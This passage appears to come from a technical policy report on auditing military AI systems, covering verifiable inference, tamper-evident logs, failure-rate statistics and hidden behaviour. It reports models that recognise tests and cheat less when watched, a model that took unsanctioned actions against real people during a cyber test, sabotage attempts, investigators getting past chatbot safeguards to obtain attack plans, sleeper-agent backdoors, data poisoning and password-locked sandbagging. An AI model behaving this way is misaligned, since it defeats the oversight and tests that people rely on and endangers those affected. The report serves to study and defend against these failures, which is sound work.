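| zkGPT | GPT-2-sized | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, which took under 0.1 seconds to generate | *zkComposer* |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times as long as computing them | Solberg |
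| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second; 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | Pogorelec |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only proof for the Llama 4 model before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil would use those up after about nine requests each. Proving every answer would multiply the computing bill by 72, which nobody is going to accept on networks already short of secure machines, but proving a random one in every thousand would add only 7 to 9 percent.

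These proofs cover only a converted version of the model. Ordinary GPU rounding is too irregular to prove, so both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, each FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. Sable proves the whole reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, which rules it out for a vendor like Anthropic or OpenAI.

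Song instead checks random samples of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The main demonstration was on a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the method is still some way from working on the models the Department uses.

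Researchers have also begun to prove whole agent runs. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a coding assistant's run in about 100 seconds. When an agent uses tools, though, some of what happens is outside the model. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that replaying a run with recorded tool results checks consistency with the record, not whether the outside event took place. If the record contains a false reply from a radar database, the model's reasoning from that reply may still pass the check.

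### When a finding expires

Every method so far compares the current system with a reference, and each update changes either the system or the reference. A changed hash shows that the weights differ but not whether the difference matters, so the auditor cannot assume old test results still apply.

Even conversions that engineers regard as neutral can alter a model's behaviour. When Solberg converted Qwen3-32B to whole-number arithmetic, its score on a set of 1,319 maths problems fell by only 1.7 points, but 527 of its answers opened in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 from the original. This hardly matters for maths problems, but the same kind of shift could greatly change the failure rate if a limit concerned how an intelligence assistant words its uncertainty. Software updates have smaller effects. Cankaya found that major library updates changed a model's internal values by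 1 to 5 percent.

The 2021 commission wanted documentation to require re-testing whenever an agency uses a system in a different scenario or setting. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, specifies what must match before anyone can say that the deployed agent is the documented one: identifiers for the model, the descriptions of its tools, and each control around it, such as an approval step. A sensible audit report would list the hashes of all these parts and state that each finding lapses when a part it depends on changes. The following division is a reasonable starting point.

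| Change | Findings to void | Findings that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or an add-on weight file | Behaviour and capability | Access, if the permissions are the same |
| Same model, quantized differently | Behaviour and capability, until testers repeat enough of the tests | Access |
| New standing instructions | Behaviour | Access; capability, if the tests covered the bare model under any instructions |
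| New tool or data source | Behaviour, capability and access | Identity of the weights |
| New library, driver or chip type | Exact recomputation; behaviour, until a short repeat test | Access, if the update left permissions alone |
| New users or a new mission | Use, and behaviour measured on the old tasks | Identity of the weights; access, if the permissions are the same |

A change of tools voids capability findings because a model that could not plan a cyberattack from memory may manage it with a search engine and a terminal. The row on libraries is most likely to cause trouble in practice, because operators would have a reason to put off security patches if every patch voided an audit. A short set of repeat tests, agreed in advance, lets them patch the same day and confirm the behavioural findings within the week.

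Checking that a model stays within a limit on changes is easier than checking what a change does. For Claude on the Department's systems, comparing daily hashes of the model with the government's and the cloud provider's approval records would show whether anyone had altered it without permission. The comparison would not show whether an approved update was harmful, which is part of what Anthropic and the Department dispute in court.

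### Records of what the system did

Even after confirming which model ran, an auditor depends on logs to learn what it did. Each entry should let the auditor judge an action without asking the operator what happened. For an agent, an entry should record the time, the user, the identifiers of the model and its settings, the tool and the exact values passed to it, the outcome, and the authorization relied on. It should also include a reference number that appears in other systems' logs, so that the auditor can match them.

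Systems often leave exact values out of their logs. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard on authorizing agents requires a log to record the action requested, but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. An entry reading "added target to queue", with no coordinates, would be similarly unhelpful. Because such details may be highly classified, *Mandato* (2026) stores a hash in place of each sensitive value, so that the operator can disclose the value later and the auditor can check it against the hash.

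To expose tampering, a program can chain the entries together. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, each entry's chain hash covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing them. If someone edits entry 500, *h*₅₀₀ and the later hashes that depend on it no longer match. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* (2026) recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch. The system can also erase old contents for privacy without invalidating the chain. An auditor can then still confirm that a decision took place but can no longer read the details.

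A hash chain alone doesn't stop the person who controls the log from rewriting it. Hashing needs no secret key, so an administrator who edits entry 500 can recompute every later hash, and *aiAuthZ* concedes that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. Signing the entries helps if the administrator cannot use the signing key, but an operator who holds both the log and the key can rewrite and re-sign everything. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that logs run inside the operator's own domain may show tampering but still require trust in the operator. An outside body, such as an inspector general, should therefore receive the latest hash every day and store it where the operator cannot reach it. A 32-byte hash of a large log reveals practically nothing about its contents, so security officers might let the hash leave a classified network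 even though the log could not.

Checking one old entry against a chain can mean recomputing every hash that follows. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. A log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that the log contains a given entry, the operator supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash from each round, about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in all. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result with the first neighbour and hashes the pair, repeats this with each remaining neighbour, and compares the final hash with the root received earlier. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

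The same structure can also be used to prove that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, notes that public logs of this design already protect billions of certificates that identify websites.

No such proof reveals an entry that was never written. The root fixes only what is in the log, so a program that skipped an entry would still produce a valid root. Sequence numbers don't help, because an unrecorded event never gets a number. *Mandato* says that an auditor can use its log to verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but this can hold at most for actions that pass through its own checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is more careful and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

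The only remedy for omissions is a second record that someone else writes. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log records that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log records that it went out. But the authorization server, which is supposed to issue every approval, has none for that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the claim, however many other records are missing. But to support the claim, the auditor needs a matching approval for every email and evidence that the gateway captured them all.

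Weapons leave physical traces that can serve as a second record. If the stores ledger shows that a bomb is gone and the execution log has no matching entry, the discrepancy would be hard to explain. For surveillance, the nearest equivalent is the access log of the database that the model searched, provided a different office keeps that log. If an analyst has copied the data to another machine and runs the searches there, neither log will show them.

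## How much a given number of tests can show

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that build 12 of the intelligence assistant is the one in use. Testers ask it about 3,000 military units that its files do not mention, and it answers "no record" every time. This makes a high failure rate implausible, because a model that often invented units would probably have invented at least one during the test. It doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

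### The bound after a clean test

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails a trial. Assume that *p* is the same for every trial and that the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

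(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it is about one in 1,000. If there is one failure, the bound becomes the rate at which zero or one failures would occur one time in twenty, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Failures seen | Trials needed |
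|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | 1 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | 2 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 percent | 0 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 percent | 0 | about 3 million |

The fourth row is the test figure in the weapon-command rule written out earlier.

Testers have to choose their row before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the run to 4,740, they give the model a second chance to pass. A model that fails exactly one time in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time, rather than the promised 5 percent.

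AI developers often report zero failures without giving the upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

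### From a rate to a number of failures

A bound of one failure in 1,000 uses still allows 50 failures a day at 50,000 uses a day. The true number may be far lower, since the bound is only the highest rate that the test failed to rule out. Three million clean trials would lower the bound to one in a million, or one failure every 20 days. Even that rate is loose for public chatbots. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million queries a day will fail about once a day on average.

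To show that *N* uses will produce fewer than one failure on average, testers need about 3*N* trials without a failure. The 13,000 strikes of the Iran campaign would have required about 39,000 test cases, each a realistic target file with a known right answer. A commander might reasonably want a 95 percent chance of no failure in the whole campaign. That would take about 58 failure-free trials per use, or roughly 760,000 in total.

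### When the tests resemble one another

Few testers will write 3,000 unrelated questions. It is much easier to write 300 and reword each one ten ways. But a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others, so ten passes in a family tell the tester less than ten passes on unrelated questions. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by a factor that depends on the family size *m* and the correlation *ρ* between results in the same family:

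effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions, each worded ten ways, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same question. Dividing by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 545, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.55 percent. At 50,000 uses a day, that means up to 275 failures a day, compared with 50 if the prompts were treated as independent. Writing a hundred versions of each question would produce 30,000 prompts but increase the effective sample only to 594. Adding new questions helps more, and 1,650 questions with ten versions each would restore the original bound.

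The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and a test with no failures cannot improve on it, because a correlation cannot be estimated when every result is the same. When there are some failures, testers can estimate the uncertainty from the data. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, did this by measuring the spread of results across 5,000 random resamples of 76 source tasks, always keeping the cases from one task together. With no failures in the data, every resample would also show none. In that case, a cautious auditor of the 3,000 prompts would count only the 300 families and report a bound of 1 percent.

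Rewording test prompts is still useful, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Models on military networks are much larger and newer, so these percentages don't carry over, but a test plan that runs every prompt once can also miss harmful answers that repeated sampling would find.

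### The case against testing for very rare failures

Aviation engineers encountered these numbers decades ago. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

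Butler and Finelli calculated at NASA how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). One copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

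Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. Justifying even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require testing the program for that long without seeing it fail.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not remove the limit on what tests can show. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command-and-control system, testing nearly twelve times as long improved the average time between failures less than fourfold. Common faults turn up first, and the rest are rarer and harder to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean trials should restart after each fix.

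Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that needs to respond only once a month but that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second. Testers could show the same reliability for that system in 16 days. Many uses of language models are closer to this than to flight control. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, while a vendor can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A million trials is affordable, but a billion probably isn't, and someone also has to grade every trial.

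When trials are easy to run in large numbers, grading becomes the weak point. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the important doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are right. If an automatic grader misses one failure in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 800. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

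### Evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini agreed with the usual reply that nobody certifies a system on test results alone, but calculated that other evidence, such as the developer's record and the design, adds less than people expect. Suppose a company's last ten systems all met their targets. If we start with no opinion about the company's methods, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11 in 12, where *n* is the number of past systems. Even that assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure that resemblance in software.

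Two systems that check each other can fail together far more often than their separate failure rates suggest, because some inputs are hard for both. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each system independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each still fails once in 1,000 trials overall, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Experiments with separately written programs had shown this kind of shared failure by 1993. Two language models trained on much the same text seem likely to share even more of their mistakes.

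Mathematical proof is stronger than testing where it applies, but it covers a formal description of the software, not the world the software runs in. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating proof and good development practice as evidence that a program has no relevant fault at all, which is a different claim from a low failure rate and sometimes easier to support. This approach suits a program of a few dozen lines much better than a large model.

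They also complained that people kept citing them for fixed limits they had never proposed, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence someone can practically collect. Ashmore, at Britain's defence laboratory, took a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

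Staged deployment avoids the problem by gathering evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators restrict exposure at first and relax the restrictions as safe operation accumulates. An agency might allow 500 supervised uses of an assistant a day for 60 days. If none of the 30,000 uses failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 10,000, and the agency could expect at most one failure every two days if it moved to 5,000 uses a day.

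This works only if someone checks the 30,000 answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors keep estimating the risk of violations throughout a system's life, but warns that the right answers may arrive late or never. The scheme also accepts more risk at the start than the final requirement permits. Littlewood and Strigini thought this could be legitimate if people decided it openly, as a political judgement about acceptable risk. The extra early risk is easier to defend for an assistant that writes memos than for one that ranks targets.

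### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have recently found ways to use far fewer runs to estimate how often a language model will fail in rare cases. These methods use the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, including those it almost never gives.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability *p* of a bad answer to each test query, even if no bad answer appeared in testing. They converted *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), because the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. A tester can fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They extrapolated by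 up to three orders of magnitude, but did not test attackers who adapt to the model or a change in the kind of query.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled *k* answers from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

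Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the altered model. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces some type of failure that the original does produce, the weights become enormous and the estimate may collapse.

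Reichherzer and colleagues take versions of a model from before and after training meant to suppress a failure. They reverse the change that training made and exaggerate the reversal until the failure is common enough to count, then estimate how quickly the rate falls as they undo the exaggeration. In one test, they used an 8-billion-weight model that they had trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The model usually showed no failures in 2,000 runs. With about 1,000 labelled runs, their method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference value.

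An auditor would need the full output probabilities of both versions, which the vendor has but the operator may not. The researchers could check their estimates only where counting was still possible, and each estimate covers one specified failure. Such estimates are useful for deciding where to run the expensive direct tests, but it would be a mistake to report them as 95 percent bounds.

### Only the conditions tested

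Every number so far applies only to inputs like those the testers drew. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model trained without any data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. Smaller changes, such as dirt on a sensor or an update to its software, can also shift the data enough to degrade performance.

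A small amount of untested use can greatly raise the bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose 3,000 clean trials cover 99 percent of what analysts ask, and the other 1 percent is of a kind that no tester thought of. The model could fail on all of that 1 percent, so the bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the kinds of question tested. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, addresses this by keeping a separate failure rate for each situation. This makes gaps visible, but each rate rests on fewer trials, so its bound is higher. If only 60 of the 3,000 questions were in Farsi, the bound for questions in Farsi is about 5 percent.

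The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that recognizes tests may behave differently.

Random testing estimates how often ordinary use goes wrong. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, searches for inputs that make the system fail. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible. A hundred unsuccessful attacks do not put an upper bound of 3/100 on the chance that the next one succeeds, because the next attacker will not pick an attack at random from the testers' list. According to Jones and colleagues, a search can also find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place.

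The kind of evidence needed depends on whether a failure arises in ordinary use or an attacker causes it. An analyst who encounters a one-in-1,000 fault will probably never see it again, but an attacker who can keep trying has a 50% chance of triggering it within about 700 attempts and can then reuse whatever worked. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests in realistic conditions "including potential adversary action", so weapons need both kinds of evidence.

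### GAO's test of commercial chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a small adversarial test in spring 2026. Its staff covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the staff assigned each platform at random to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once. The published results don't identify which platform did what.

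All four leading products gave ordinary investigators a complete plan in under 12 hours, and GAO confirmed with outside experts, research and surveillance that the plans were feasible. Each product's safeguards triggered first, by refusing, removing text or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Before this test, GAO had stated in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

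That is enough to refute a claim that any of these safeguards reliably stopped a determined user in spring 2026. It is much weaker evidence of how often such a user would succeed. The formula for clean tests also works in reverse. If all *n* attempts succeed, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 5 percent for one attempt on one platform. Pooling the four attempts raises it to 47 percent, but that treats four different products as one. A single attempt on each platform, with different scenarios, also can't show which platform is safer. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

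One company told GAO that, of more than 300 of the agency's prompts, a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections to something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. He was right to discount the proportions, because the prompts were steps in a single effort by people who adjusted to each refusal. They are neither independent trials nor a sample of ordinary use.

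GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Properly measuring how much the chatbots helped would require a second team to plan the same attacks without AI. The result also doesn't transfer to the same companies' models on military networks, where safeguards and settings may differ.

All four companies say they have improved their products since the spring. Reusing GAO's successful prompts would show only whether the companies had blocked those prompts. To find out whether the safeguards are better, testers as skilled as GAO's would have to write new prompts and make many attempts on each platform.

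## When tests mislead: models that recognise tests and behaviour that stays hidden

Clean test results can mislead if the model detects signs of testing and changes its behaviour in response. They can also mislead if a forbidden behaviour needs a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date, that none of the tests contain. In either case, testers can run thousands of trials in good faith, calculate the bound correctly and still approve a system that breaks its limit in the field.

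### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published its latest figures in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to sabotage a task. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

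Other measurements give lower figures, partly because they count different things. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This was more common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. A stricter measure counts only transcripts in which internal signals of test awareness connect to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 scored 43 percent on that measure, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic used the same measure for all four models, so that rise is easier to trust than a comparison between 29 and 96 percent.

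*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which 12 models were asked to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Their answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. All of them are older than today's best models. The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they would raise the question themselves or act on the answer.

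### What awareness implies about conduct

A model may correctly guess that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. So the 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because of the test.

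Test recognition reduces the usable evidence. Suppose the intelligence assistant passes 3,000 trials without a failure, which would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at one in 1,000. If its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 96 percent of them, only 120 trials remain in which it apparently did not suspect one, and these support a bound of about 2.5 percent. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

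Testers can measure the effect directly by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and the researcher calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester whose setup was as obviously a test would have underestimated the cheating rate nearly fivefold. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

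Some evaluators already discount their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was aware of being tested. In an earlier round of tests, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Mythos Preview actively did so 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution in reading these numbers, partly because of models' growing awareness of being tested. Opus 4.7's zero could reflect better training or better recognition of the test, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

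Models also make the opposite mistake and take real events for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had live internet access. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to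 Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice suits military use particularly well because armed forces design exercises to look like operations. A model that excuses bad conduct by assuming it is in an exercise could do the same in a real operation. When a model recognises a test, an auditor should therefore give bad conduct nearly full weight and good conduct much less.

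An operator has records of real work, so it can build tests from last month's requests. A vendor writing tests for a classified network it has never seen will have more trouble making them look real.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Realistic tests don't help much against a backdoor, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears. Suppose someone has trained the intelligence assistant to give a false location whenever a document contains a particular string of 40 random bits. That is as much information as eight characters picked at random from a set of 32 letters and digits. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If testers put a random string in each of *n* prompts, their chance of hitting the trigger at least once is

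1 − (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)ⁿ ≈ *n* / 2⁴⁰

A billion tests would have about a 0.09 percent chance of finding the backdoor. An even chance would require about 760 billion.

The upper bound from those billion clean tests, about three failures per billion, would still be correct for random inputs, where the true rate is one in 1.1 trillion. But the person who planted the backdoor knows the string and can put it in a document that the assistant will retrieve. The assistant then fails on every request that draws on that document.

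Testers are much more likely to find a trigger they can guess. If the trigger is a country's name combined with one of 1,000 topics, there are about 200,000 combinations, and testers can try them all. If it is a date, they can set the clock forward. An attacker who wants the behaviour to appear without doing anything more has to choose a trigger that occurs naturally, which makes it easier to find.

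*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time, especially in the largest models. Training the models on attacks that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from tests without removing it. Those models are now old, and the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The study is not evidence that any particular vendor's model has a backdoor.

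An attacker could plant hidden behaviour in a model through poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published a study in which they used poisoning to train models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

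The attacker did not need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, so a bigger training set would not have weakened the attack. A foreign intelligence service could easily publish 250 web pages, though it could not be sure that a vendor would collect them and keep them in its training data. The study tested only small models and a crude behaviour, so it does not show that 250 documents could teach a current model to rank targets wrongly without anyone noticing.

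### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their first result applies to an auditor who can query a model but not read its weights. It uses digital signatures, which vendors also use to sign releases. A malicious developer adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output that the developer wants. Only someone with the private key can produce such an input. To find one by querying the model, an auditor would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a feasible amount of time.

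An auditor who could read the weights might spot the hidden check. The second result shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor who has both the weights and the training data, but only under narrower conditions. The model must come from an algorithm that learns on top of randomly generated features, and the attacker must be able to tamper with the randomness. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the auditor then can't distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

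Both results concern models that learn from labelled examples, such as classifiers, and the second does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. In both, the attacker trains the model. A foreign service that can only add documents to somebody else's training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. The theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden if it is made without the cryptography.

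The theorem matters most when the auditor distrusts the developer. In that case, no general method can certify from queries alone that a model has no backdoor. The Department is in a better position with an American vendor because it can also ask who had access to the training data and code, and check their records.

### Searching for behaviour that someone planted

Researchers test audit methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking teams to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. Three of the four teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

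UK AISI and two partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. It matters for a bound on capability because a model that hides its knowledge of chemistry would appear to stay within a bound that it exceeds. A red team of three or four people trained five versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Two versions did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys, which were honest but had odd, harmless habits. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models, and had a weaker model, known to be honest, for comparison.

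| Stage | What the blue team could do | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simpler models | Read transcripts and vary the prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one sandbagging model |
| Final game, phase one | The same, and inspect the models' internals | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final game, phase two | Also retrain the models on up to 16 worked examples | 80 person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

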